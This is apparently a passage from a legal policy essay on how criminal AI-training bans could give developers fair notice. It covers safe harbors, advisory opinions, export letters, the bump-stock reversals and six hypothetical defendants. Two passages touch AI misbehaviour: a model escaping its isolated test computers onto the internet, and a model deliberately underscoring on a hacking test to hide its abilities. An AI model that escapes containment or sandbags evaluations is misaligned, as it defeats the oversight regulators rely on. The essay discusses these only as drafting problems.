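The counting rule gives much better notice, because a developer can apply it to its own records before starting a run. But it is unfair to the company with the year-old model, which wasn't trying to evade anything, and it misses the company that waits 25 months. A longer period would catch more evasion but also more innocent companies.

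Banking law uses both methods. A bank has to add together cash transactions on the same day if it knows they are for one person. Someone who spreads the money over several days or several banks, as Ratzlaf did, escapes that count but may still commit the crime of structuring. An AI law could likewise use the counting rule for most cases and a narrow purpose clause for the gaps:

> A developer also loses the safe harbor if it delayed a run, or had another company perform it, and would not have done so without the counting rule.

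This clause doesn't affect a company that plans a small run. It applies to two specific acts, and the jury has to decide only why the developer did one of them. Its evidence would be messages, budgets and chip bookings. A company whose chips arrived late would keep its protection even if it was pleased about the effect on its total. Mixed motives would make trials difficult, but the question for the jury would still be clear.

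The consequences of a mistake depend on which offense applies outside the safe harbor. If the main offense is recklessly building a system with forbidden abilities, a developer that miscounts its training runs loses only the guarantee of protection, and prosecutors still have to prove the offense. If the offense is training above the limit without a license, the miscount could be enough to make the developer guilty. In that case, Congress should require proof that the developer knew about the earlier runs, which would protect an engineer who continued training a model without knowing its history.

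The statute could also restore the *Ratzlaf* requirement for this offense, so that prosecutors would have to prove the developer knew that dividing the training was illegal. That would rarely help a large laboratory, whose lawyers will have read the statute, but it could protect from conviction a hobbyist who merged a few models from the internet without knowing this was illegal.

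## Advisory opinions and official classifications

An advisory opinion is an agency's written answer on whether planned conduct would break the law. A hobbyist who isn't sure whether she may merge two models could request one. Sanders and Casar say their new regulator would have "model review processes", and these could include a procedure for advisory opinions.

### What a chance to ask does for a vague law

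Until Congress loosened it in 1993, the Hatch Act forbade most federal employees to take "an active part in political management or in political campaigns". A lower court struck down that ban because it thought employees could learn what the phrase meant only by searching an "impenetrable jungle" of rulings by the Civil Service Commission, which enforced the Act.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *CSC v. Letter Carriers* (1973). By then the Commission had condensed its rulings into regulations that listed 13 permitted activities, such as displaying a political button, and 13 forbidden ones, such as driving voters to the polls for a party. The Court also considered it important that an employee could ask the Commission and so remove any doubt, "at least insofar as the Commission itself is concerned".

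Under an AI ban, an answer that binds only the agency wouldn't stop a prosecutor in another department from bringing charges. The employees also risked losing their jobs, while developers could face 20 years in prison.

The advice in *Letter Carriers* supplemented a public list. If Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it and told developers to ask officials what the ban covered, the officials would know no more than the developers. A developer who received a letter in reply would have notice, but the officials would have invented the rule it contained. The Supreme Court condemned that kind of unguided discretion in *Kolender*.

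### Why a judge can't answer in advance

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". In 1793, Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson sent the justices 29 questions about America's duties as a neutral country in a European war, and they declined to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in a challenge to the Hatch Act, *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947). It declined to decide the claims of employees who only wanted to take part in campaigns, but it decided the case of George Poole, a worker at the Philadelphia mint whom the Civil Service Commission had already moved to dismiss.

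Courts have since become more willing to hear people who face a real threat of prosecution. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police had threatened to arrest a man for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War, and had arrested his companion. The Supreme Court let him sue without getting arrested himself. In *Babbitt v. United Farm Workers National Union* (1979), the Court let a union challenge parts of an Arizona farm labor law before any prosecution. The union could not challenge the part about access to employers' property until it wanted access to particular sites and had reason to expect a refusal.

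A laboratory would therefore need to describe a particular training run it was ready to start and show that prosecutors were likely to object. A warning from the department would help its case, while a promise not to prosecute might end the lawsuit. Most of the successful early suits involved speech, so if training is only conduct, the laboratory would have to persuade the court that its right to a clear criminal law is enough to support the suit.

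A challenge to a state ban could be delayed further while state courts interpret the law. In *Federation of Labor v. McAdory* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether parts of an Alabama labor law were vague before state courts had interpreted them. But the Court refused to wait in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), a challenge to loyalty oaths by about 64 staff, teachers and students at the University of Washington, because delay would have discouraged speech and the justices didn't think state judges could resolve the vagueness through interpretation.

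Suing over an agency's decision is often easier than suing over the statute. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps decided that federal water law covered Minnesota wetlands where companies wanted to mine peat. The Supreme Court let the companies sue immediately, because the opposite decision would have protected them from government enforcement suits for five years. A developer could make the same argument if officials classified its model as forbidden.

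Developers may be unable to challenge informal advice in court. In *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. O'Connor* (1984), unions sued over a letter about voter registration drives from the office that then enforced the Hatch Act. The trial judge told them to request an opinion on their own plans, and the appeals court held that the dispute wasn't ready for a court to decide. Congress could avoid this problem by giving developers 60 days to challenge an unfavorable opinion in court.

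### Four offices that answer questions

American agencies already run several systems of this kind.

| | Foreign bribery: Justice Department | Kickbacks: health inspector general | Campaign money: Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Export classification: Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Companies and people under the bribery law, about their own planned deals | Parties to an actual or planned arrangement | Anyone, about their own planned activity | Anyone who needs to know which export rules apply to a product |
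| Deadline | 30 days from a complete request | 60 days from acceptance | 60 days, or 20 for some candidates near an election | 14 days from a complete request |
| Binding force | Presumption that the deal is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut | Binds the health department and the person who asked | Protects the person who asked and others in essentially the same position | Settles the category, with no statutory immunity |
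| Publication | Yes | Yes, usually without names | Yes, including the request | No |
| Number | About 60 since 1980 | More than 400 since 1997 | Well over 1,000 since 1975 | Usually thousands a year |

Companies have asked the Justice Department for opinions on foreign bribery little more than once a year, although foreign bribery is a serious crime and thousands of companies do business abroad. A company that asks has to describe a doubtful deal to prosecutors and wait for an answer, which the department then publishes. A favorable answer gives the company only a presumption that the deal complies with the bribery law. AI companies would probably not use an office that offered opinions on the same terms.

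The Federal Election Commission offers the strongest protection, since people who rely on its advisory opinions in good faith are immune from penalties under the election laws. But it needs four votes to issue an opinion, so it had to stop issuing them when it lost too many members in 2019 and again in 2025. To avoid such gaps, an AI office should let a single official sign opinions, with a deputy to sign them when the post is vacant.

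One of the bribery opinions suggests how officials could answer a question about a model that doesn't exist yet. In 2008, Halliburton wanted to bid for a British company but couldn't inspect its records for bribes beforehand. The Justice Department said it didn't intend to act against Halliburton over the purchase if Halliburton inspected the riskiest business within 90 days of the purchase and the rest within 180. A developer likewise can't know what a model will be able to do before training it. Officials could approve the plan on condition that the developer tests the model on set dates and stops training if the model exceeds a stated score.

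### Letters that nobody asked for

Under several of its export rules, the Commerce Department can also notify a single company, without being asked, that a particular sale now requires a license, even though no published rule required one the day before. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, after the wording of the rules. If an official gives the notice by telephone, written notice must follow within two working days. Someone who willfully ignores the license requirement can go to prison for up to 20 years.

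On 26 August 2022, the department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia told its investors five days later, and the government published a general rule on 7 October. In April 2025 the department used another letter to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The company announced that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion.

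A letter restricting a training method gives clear notice to the company that receives it. A department of AI could send one within days of learning that a new method was dangerous, faster than it could add the method to a published list. But the company's rivals could keep using the method, unaware of the restriction, and officials could use letters to punish a company they disliked. Congress could require every letter to apply criteria written in the statute and to expire after 90 days unless officials had published the same restriction for everyone.

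### When officials give the wrong answer

Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, but courts make an exception for people whom the government misled. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating subversive activities told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio immunity law had removed that privilege, and the state convicted them for refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned convictions for refusals that relied on the commission's assurances, and compared the state's conduct to entrapment.

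*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) extended this protection to advice about an imprecise word. Elton Cox, a minister, led about 2,000 students in a civil rights protest in Baton Rouge. The police chief allowed them to stand across the street from a courthouse, but Louisiana then convicted Cox of demonstrating "near" it. The Supreme Court accepted that officials may have to decide on the spot what "near" means, but it held that the state couldn't punish Cox for relying on their decision.

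Companies can use the defense too. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), a company had discharged industrial waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court read an 1899 statute to forbid this, but the Army Corps of Engineers had long read it as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the company should have been allowed to prove that the Corps' regulations had misled it.

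Section 2.04(3) of the Model Penal Code gives a defense to someone who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later turns out to be wrong. The statement must be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for that law. The defendant must prove the reliance.

For a developer, the defense has several gaps. An opinion from California's regulators would not usually protect her against a federal charge, and a private lawyer's advice is not an official statement at all. She would also have to show that she had told the officials the relevant facts. And she would learn whether the defense had worked only at trial, so Congress should write the protection into the statute:

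> A developer who trains and uses a model as described in a favorable opinion commits no offense under this Act, even if a court later finds that the opinion was wrong.

### Bump stocks

Owners of bump stocks, which are attachments that help a rifle fire rapidly, relied on official letters for about a decade before the government reversed its position. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had to decide whether a rifle fitted with a bump stock was a machine gun. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger".

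ATF had already reversed itself once. In 2002 it told the inventor of the Akins Accelerator, a similar device with an internal spring, that the device was not a machine gun. In 2006, after examining the device as sold, the agency decided that it was. Owners could keep it if they removed the spring. The inventor sued and lost, and another court denied him compensation.

Between 2008 and 2017, ATF issued ten letters that classified some bump stocks as lawful. The letters gave different reasons, and ATF's *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018) acknowledged that none of them had examined the word "automatically" at length. In October 2017, a man using rifles with bump stocks killed at least 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas. ATF reversed its position in December 2018. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy their devices or hand them in, and the Department of Justice offered no compensation.

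The Trace (2024) reported a government estimate that as many as 520,000 bump stocks were in circulation. ATF estimated that owners would lose property worth $102.5 million. But ATF's *Revising Machine Gun Definition in Response to Supreme Court Decision* (2026) reports that owners surrendered only about 965 devices to the agency. Others may have destroyed theirs at home, but the low number of surrenders suggests that officials would also have trouble recalling a model that thousands of people had downloaded with official approval.

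ATF presented its rule as a clarification of the existing statute. The Regulatory Review's *After Cargill, ATF’s Legal Woes Are Likely to Continue* (2024) points out that this implied the devices had in essence always been machine guns. On that reading, owners had been committing a felony from the day they bought one. ATF said it would hold people liable only for keeping a device after the deadline. An owner charged over earlier possession could have relied on the letters as a defense, but that defense would have been very weak for possession after the deadline.

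ATF also rejected the argument that its letters had authorized people to own the devices. It said the letters had only advised that the devices weren't machine guns. An AI statute should remove this distinction by making a favorable opinion count as authorization. It should also let officials withdraw an opinion only for future conduct, and with time for developers to comply. Under a similar rule, the health inspector general doesn't punish people who relied on an opinion in good faith and stop promptly when it is withdrawn.

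Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-rights advocate, surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. He won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The majority found that a rifle with a bump stock doesn't fire "automatically" by a single function of the trigger, because the shooter must release and re-engage the trigger for every shot while pushing the rifle forward. The Regulatory Review's *The Court Reaffirms that Agencies Cannot Rewrite Laws* (2024) quotes the justices expressing surprise that ATF could argue that it does after taking the opposite position "for almost a decade".

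In May 2026, ATF deleted the bump stock rule from its regulations, and people who had handed in bump stocks could get them back. A bump stock still works after seven years, but a frontier model would be obsolete, so an AI developer who obeyed a mistaken classification and won in court five years later would recover almost nothing of value. The statute should therefore give courts a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, to decide challenges to classifications.

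*Cargill* also means a developer can't assume a court will accept the department's reading of the law. Two weeks later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Without the written protection suggested above, a developer might rely on a favorable opinion that was wrong from the day it was issued.

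### An opinion procedure for training runs

A developer who wants an opinion should have to disclose everything that could change the answer:

- the planned number of operations, the training method and the kinds of data
- any earlier model that the run starts from or learns from
- all test results and internal forecasts for related models, including abandoned ones
- the tools the finished model will have, and whether it may change code that trains other models
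- every earlier request about the same project, including withdrawn ones

The company's safety officer would sign the request. Officials shouldn't give an opinion on what executives intend or know, because they can't check it and it can change after the letter arrives.

The deadline for an answer has to suit the length of a training run. At $2 an hour per chip, 35,000 chips cost about $1.7 million a day. If they stood idle for the 60 days the health inspector general may take, the developer would lose about $100 million, more than half the cost of a 100-day run. It could avoid most of that loss by applying while still preparing data, and 30 days should be enough for officials to review a written plan.

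Questions that come up during training need faster answers. If a test score passed the limit in the opinion, the developer would have to stop training, and each idle day would cost the same $1.7 million. Officials could probably compare a score with a limit in five days, but they couldn't settle a hard question about a model's abilities that quickly, since OpenAI's own staff took 26 days to go from suspecting that Astra had critical cyber abilities to believing it.

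An opinion also has to specify which changes end its protection.

| What changes after the opinion | Effect on the protection |
|---|---|
| The developer restarts from a saved copy after a hardware failure | It continues |
| The run uses up to 10 percent more operations than planned | It continues |
| The run goes beyond that margin | It ends for any further training |
| The developer adds a new kind of data or training method | It ends for any training that uses the addition |
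| The developer gives the finished model new tools | It ends for use with those tools |
| A test score passes the stated limit | It ends for everything except stopping, reporting and securing the model |

The protection should always cover what the developer did before the change. Otherwise, an engineer who added one new dataset in the third month could make the first two months of work criminal.

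Congress must also decide what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If silence counts as approval, a dangerous training run could become legal because an understaffed office fell behind, but if it counts as refusal, officials could stop the whole industry by not answering requests. Merger law takes a middle course. Companies planning a large merger can usually go ahead if the government does nothing during a waiting period, typically 30 days, but the government can still sue them later.

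An AI developer that asked for an opinion on a project below 10^25 operations could be protected from prosecution until officials answered and, if the answer was no, for a few days more while it stopped. Above that size, the developer would have to wait for an answer before proceeding, but it could ask a court to order one within 14 days. An opinion wouldn't replace a license if the law also required one.

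### How developers could misuse it

The easiest way to abuse an advisory opinion process is to leave an inconvenient fact out of the request. In 2006, the health inspector general issued an opinion approving a plan by Caring Voice Coalition, a charity that used drug companies' donations to help patients pay for medicine. The office withdrew the opinion in 2017 because the charity had given donors patient information that could help them connect their donations with sales of their own drugs, which it had certified it would not do. An advisory opinion issued to an AI developer should have no effect if the developer left out a fact that would probably have changed the answer. Requiring developers to submit all test results, rather than the "relevant" ones, would make it harder to excuse an omission as a judgment about relevance.

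A developer could also shop for a favorable answer by asking several agencies, applying through different subsidiaries, or withdrawing a request when officials seem skeptical. Congress could give one office sole authority to issue opinions and treat companies under common control as one applicant. The office should keep withdrawn requests on file. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which issues private rulings on taxes, can alert its auditors when a taxpayer withdraws a ruling request.

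A large laboratory might send the office hundreds of slightly different requests to delay its rivals or make officials miss a deadline. The office could combine similar requests, limit how many each company can have pending, and count the response period only from the date a request is complete. It could also charge large companies for the time spent on their requests, as the health inspector general does, and answer small developers for free.

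The Federal Election Commission lets other people rely on an earlier advisory opinion if their plans are "materially indistinguishable" from the ones it describes. The same rule would work for a legal question, such as whether discarded training attempts count toward a compute limit. It would be dangerous for a judgment about a model's abilities, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Opinions about a model's abilities should protect only the developer who asked, only for the model described, and for no more than a year.

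### Private letters as the real criminal law

Critics could object that developers would end up following officials' letters instead of the statute. Few executives would risk 20 years in prison to prove that officials had misread the law, so an unfavorable letter would usually end a project. Companies with experienced lawyers and contacts in the department would learn what officials accept, while others would have to guess. Export classifications already work partly this way because the answers are confidential.

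Publishing the opinions would solve much of this. The office could release each one within 30 days, leaving out trade secrets and instructions for dangerous uses, and publish a yearly summary of its positions. The justices in *Letter Carriers* relied on such a summary to answer the complaint about thousands of scattered rulings. Some opinions on AI would still be hard to follow, because officials couldn't publish a test that shows how to build a biological weapon.

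Congress could also prevent officials from using letters to expand the crime. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that when Congress adopted the Civil Service Commission's existing rulings in 1940, it allowed the Commission to refine them but not to make them more severe. Election law similarly requires the FEC to announce a new rule of law through a regulation, not an advisory opinion. ATF notes that Executive Order 14294 requires agencies that create crimes by regulation to describe the forbidden conduct and the mens rea for each element. A department of AI should have to do the same before it forbids anything new.

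An unfavorable letter could still help prove at trial that a developer knew the law covered her model. But she should be free to argue that the officials were wrong, and the jury should have to decide for itself whether each element of the crime has been proved.

With these limits, the objection is fairly weak against a ban that uses a compute limit or named tests, because the letters would settle only marginal cases and a judge could check them against the statute. It is much stronger against a ban on systems that "exceed" people in "most domains". Officials would have to decide which domains count and which people to compare a system with, and a judge would have no standard in the statute for reviewing their letters.

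## A sample offense applied to six developers

The offense below is hypothetical and does not come from any bill. It combines a license rule based on training compute with a duty to stop and report once a test reveals a dangerous ability.

> 1. It is a crime, punishable by up to 5 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI model past a total of 10^26 operations without a license.
> 2. It is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to know of a listed finding about a model and knowingly miss either deadline in section 3.
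> 3. A person who learns of a listed finding has 24 hours to stop training, using and supplying the model, except for tests on isolated computers, and 72 hours to report to the Department.
> 4. A listed finding is that the model, with any software the person used or supplied, scored at least 50 percent on a test in Schedule A.
> 5. Section 1 does not cover a person whose own training of the model totals less than 10^24 operations over 24 months.
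> 6. The Department must answer questions about planned conduct within 30 days. Conduct that matches a favorable answer is not a crime under this Act.

The limit in section 1 comes from Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. Quiver Quantitative, a data website that tracks bills, summarizes that limit as the computing power a system needs "for its operation". A defendant could read those words as the computing used to run a model, so the sample says "train". The three tests in Schedule A measure hacking, the design of biological weapons, and AI research without human direction.

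The six cases and their numbers are invented too. Each is judged under both the sample and S. 5493, using the bill's wording as its sponsors and the press have reported it. In every case, both laws took effect on 1 January 2028, the bill's temporary pause has ended because the new department is running, and the large laboratories have the charters that the bill requires.

### A laboratory that wants to build superintelligence

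On 3 February 2028, a laboratory tells investors that it will build "a system better than people at every mental task". The laboratory applied for a training license in October and has heard nothing. On 1 March it starts training anyway, on rented chips. The run passes 10^26 operations on 31 March and ends after 90 days at 3 × 10^26. The finished model scores 31 percent on the hacking test and lower on the other two.

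The laboratory is guilty of unlicensed training under the sample because it passed the limit, knew the size of its run, and knew it had no license. It isn't guilty under section 2, because no score reached 50 percent.

The laboratory's lawyers could point out that the sample doesn't specify whether calculations that the chips repeat to save memory count toward the total. This is a gap in the drafting, but it doesn't help the laboratory, because leaving out the repeated calculations would reduce the total by about a quarter at most, to 2.25 × 10^26. The department's slowness is no defense either, because under *Poulos* the laboratory should have gone to court before it started.

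The sample offense also covers the laboratory's engineers if they knew the size of the run and that nobody had issued a license. S. 5493 would apparently send only certain decisionmakers at a company to prison.

Under S. 5493, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the laboratory had succeeded. Their expert finds that the model beats people in 58 of 100 domains, but the defense's expert, using a different list of domains, finds that it beats them in only 41.

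An attempt would be easier to prove. A system better than people at every mental task exceeds them "across most domains" however the domains are listed, so prosecutors could rely on the laboratory's stated goal without measuring the model. The laboratory would reply that nobody can intend to build something the law hasn't properly defined. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, a judge would probably answer that this goal falls within any reading of the definition. The executives would then face up to 20 years in prison, unless the judge followed *Johnson* and struck down the whole definition.

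### A licensed laboratory that finds a dangerous ability and stops

Another laboratory has a license for a run of 4 × 10^26 operations. When the run reaches 2 × 10^26, engineers test a saved copy, and it scores 57 percent on the hacking test. The safety officer reads the result at 9 a.m. on 7 March. Training stops 11 hours later, at 8 p.m., and the laboratory's report reaches the department at 3 p.m. on 9 March, 54 hours after the officer read the result. A contractor continues testing the model on computers that the contractor has described in writing as isolated. On 12 March the model gets onto the internet from one of them for 40 minutes.

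MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which its Claude models reached the internet from other organizations' test environments and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

The laboratory knew of a listed finding, but it met both deadlines. The only doubt concerns its tests, because the sample offense allows them only on isolated computers and one computer wasn't isolated. If charged, the laboratory would be acquitted, because prosecutors would have to prove that it knowingly went on using the model in a forbidden way, and it had the contractor's written assurance. The defense could also argue that "isolated" is vague, since a computer with no direct internet connection might still be on a company network that has one, but it wouldn't need to win that argument. A laboratory that resumed testing on the same computer on 13 March would have a much weaker case.

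This laboratory has less certainty under S. 5493. It had estimated in its plan a 25 percent chance that the model would learn to hack, and a jury could call that a substantial risk. The sponsors' summaries don't mention any period in which a developer can stop without being punished. The laboratory also possesses a system with a forbidden trait, because it is keeping the model for testing.

The laboratory's best defense is that officials approved the run after reading the 25 percent estimate in its plan. It could cite *Raley* and argue that the approval made the risk justifiable. It could also argue that someone must hold a model while the department supervises the removal of its dangerous capabilities. The laboratory would probably win, but it might have to go through a trial first.

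### A laboratory that cancels a test

A third laboratory has a license for 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to run the hacking test on 12 June. On 10 June an engineer writes to the executives that the model has an 85 percent chance of scoring above 50 percent. They believe her and cancel the test. They start selling the model on 1 July. On 14 September an outside researcher publishes a score of 63 percent for the same model. The laboratory withdraws the model the next morning and reports the finding on 16 September.

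The model has been on sale for 75 days, and the laboratory has committed no crime under the sample offense. The laboratory had a license, so it didn't break section 1. Section 2 requires a listed finding, which section 4 defines as a score, and there was no score until 14 September.

Prosecutors would cite *Global-Tech* to accuse the executives of willful blindness, but that doctrine applies only to facts that already exist. On 12 June the model could probably have scored 63 percent, but it hadn't scored anything. The defense could fairly argue that the statute gave no warning that a canceled test counts as a finding. If a court stretched the definition to include a canceled test, the executives could rely on *Bouie*. The department could only revoke the laboratory's license.

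Drafters could fix this by defining a finding as the ability to reach the score, so that the engineer's warning would count as evidence of what the executives knew. They could also have someone other than the developer run the tests. The copy of S. 2938 on Congress.wiki calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible, and a formal report to each developer on the risks that testing identified. If such a report counted as a listed finding, a developer couldn't avoid a finding by canceling its own tests.

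S. 5493 deals with this laboratory better, and the executives would probably be convicted under it. Recklessness doesn't depend on a test score, and executives who believed the engineer and then canceled the test plainly saw the risk. Their lawyers could attack the words "could lead to", but not if the court treated the six traits as a complete list, because hacking is on it. The September score would help prove that the model had the ability in July.

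### A small firm that adds tools to an open model

Five people run a firm that looks for security flaws in software. In March they download a model that a licensed laboratory trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and released to the public. On its own, the model scores 34 percent on the hacking test. On 2 April the firm asks the department whether it may train the model further without a license, and on 20 April the department says yes. The further training takes 2 × 10^21 operations.

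The firm then writes a program that lets the model use ordinary security tools and work on one target for eight hours. It sells the resulting system to 40 companies, which use it to check their own software. On 18 May a customer emails the founder to say that he ran the hacking test three times. The system broke into 11 of the 20 targets on the first run and 9 on each of the other two. She works out that the average is 48 percent, decides there is nothing to report, and keeps selling the system.

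The firm is safe under section 1. The model's total training is above the license limit, but the firm's own share is one five-hundredth of what the safe harbor allows. The department's letter is a further defense. Neither protects the firm under section 2, because the safe harbor doesn't apply to that section and the letter didn't mention the tools.

A score of 11 out of 20 is 55 percent, so prosecutors would say that the founder knew of a listed finding on 18 May. She would answer that the statute doesn't specify whether to count the best attempt or the average. If one good attempt counts, anybody could produce a finding about a borderline model by running the test enough times. Prosecutors would reply that 55 percent is "a score" under section 4. Both readings are reasonable, so a judge could well apply the rule of lenity and acquit her. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding "on average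 over ten attempts" to section 4.

The larger problem is that adding tools to a model requires no training, so a limit on training compute will never cover it. Another proposal may take a different approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, includes "material modification" among the terms the bill would define. A criminal law that used the phrase would have to settle whether connecting a model to new tools counts as modifying it.

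The founder's liability under S. 5493 is hard to predict. It depends on how well a system must hack to have the forbidden trait, and the reported wording sets no minimum. If 34 percent is enough, she may have possessed a forbidden system since March, along with everyone else who downloaded the model. She would have a good as-applied vagueness argument for that period, when she had little reason to suspect that a widely used model was illegal. The argument would be weaker after 18 May, when she knew that her product could break into about half the targets.

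### A professor who publishes a better training method

On 4 September a university professor publishes a method that cuts the compute needed to train a model by a factor of 12. To demonstrate it, she trained a model with 6 × 10^22 operations that performs as well as an older one trained with 7.2 × 10^23. Her model scores 3 percent on the hacking test.

The only element of either crime in the sample that she meets is having no license, and she didn't need one. But anyone who reads her paper can now match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 8.3 × 10^24, and doesn't need a license to do it.

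Her own model would be too weak for a charge under S. 5493. A determined prosecutor might instead use the penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and argue that she showed others how to build powerful models without attracting attention. She would reply that a scientist can't tell from the word "circumvent" which discoveries to keep to herself, and that publishing an idea is speech. *Junger* would help her even if she had also published the code. She would almost certainly win. To stop papers like hers, Congress would have to restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, and a court would examine that restriction much more strictly.

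### An investor and a cloud provider

The laboratory that announced its goal on 3 February needed an investor and a cloud company to train its model. The investor heard the announcement and gave the laboratory $300 million that day, expecting the license to arrive before training started. The cloud company rented it about 96,000 chips for 90 days, for about $415 million. On 20 March, the cloud company's compliance officer calculated that the run would soon pass 10^26 operations and asked for the license number. The laboratory answered that its application was "pending", and the cloud company left the chips on.

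Neither trained a model, so neither broke section 1 directly. But a general federal law punishes anyone who helps another person commit a federal crime, if the helper knows about the crime and intends to help. The investor didn't know that the laboratory would train without a license, so she isn't guilty.

The cloud company did know, 11 days before the run passed the limit. It would argue that the sample offense mentions only people who train models, but this argument is weak because the law on aiding and abetting applies to every federal crime. Its better argument is that it wanted only the rent, since a business can sell its usual service to a customer without sharing the customer's aims. A jury could still convict the company because it could have cut off access to the chips and chose not to.

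A clearer law would make cloud companies check for a license before renting out more than a stated number of chips. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the plan required by that bill must include proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud inputs, so officials might eventually have the same information as the compliance officer.

The investor is at greater risk under S. 5493, which reportedly forbids funding a system with a precursor trait. She can't deny that she heard the laboratory's goal. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the model has one of the traits, and a hacking score of 31 percent may not be enough. She would also argue that she couldn't have examined the model on 3 February because it didn't exist yet. The cloud company could be charged with possession if the laboratory stored the model on the company's disks, even if the company couldn't open the files.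 A court would probably want clearer wording before imprisoning anyone for that.

### The results

| Defendant | Sample offense | S. 5493 as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that wants superintelligence | Guilty of unlicensed training, up to 5 years | Probably guilty of attempt, up to 20 years, if the definition survives |
| Licensed laboratory that stops | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, because officials approved its plan |
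| Laboratory that cancels the test | Not guilty | Executives probably guilty |
| Small firm that adds tools | Doubtful, though lenity favors the founder | Doubtful, with a better vagueness argument before 18 May |
| Professor | Not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Investor | Not guilty | Doubtful |
| Cloud company | Possibly guilty of helping | Doubtful |

The sample offense gives a firm answer in five of the seven rows, but one of those answers, for the laboratory that canceled its test, is clearly wrong.

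### Whom the sample misses and whom it catches

Besides canceling the test, a company could legally build a dangerous model under the sample by using the professor's method to stay below the license limit, where no tests are required. Casar complained to reporters, according to Roll Call, that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. The sample would still let AI companies do this below the license limit.

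A model could also hide what it can do. Deceiving humans is one of the traits that S. 5493 would ban, but Schedule A has no test for it. If a model deliberately scored 20 percent on the hacking test when it could have scored 80, its developer could sell it without breaking the law.

At the other extreme, suppose a company uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only reads medical scans. Its executives know about the license rule but assume it doesn't apply to hospital software. They could get up to five years in prison, because the sample's only safe harbor is for people who do little training. Roll Call reports that Casar was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", so he might not want to imprison these executives. A safe harbor for narrow systems would protect them.

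Section 2 can be even harsher. A founder might shut her model down within an hour of learning of a listed finding and lock up every copy, but delay the report for five days while she looks for a lawyer. She would face the same 20-year maximum as a founder who kept selling the model. A judge could give her a much shorter sentence, but it would be better to make late reporting a separate, lesser offense.
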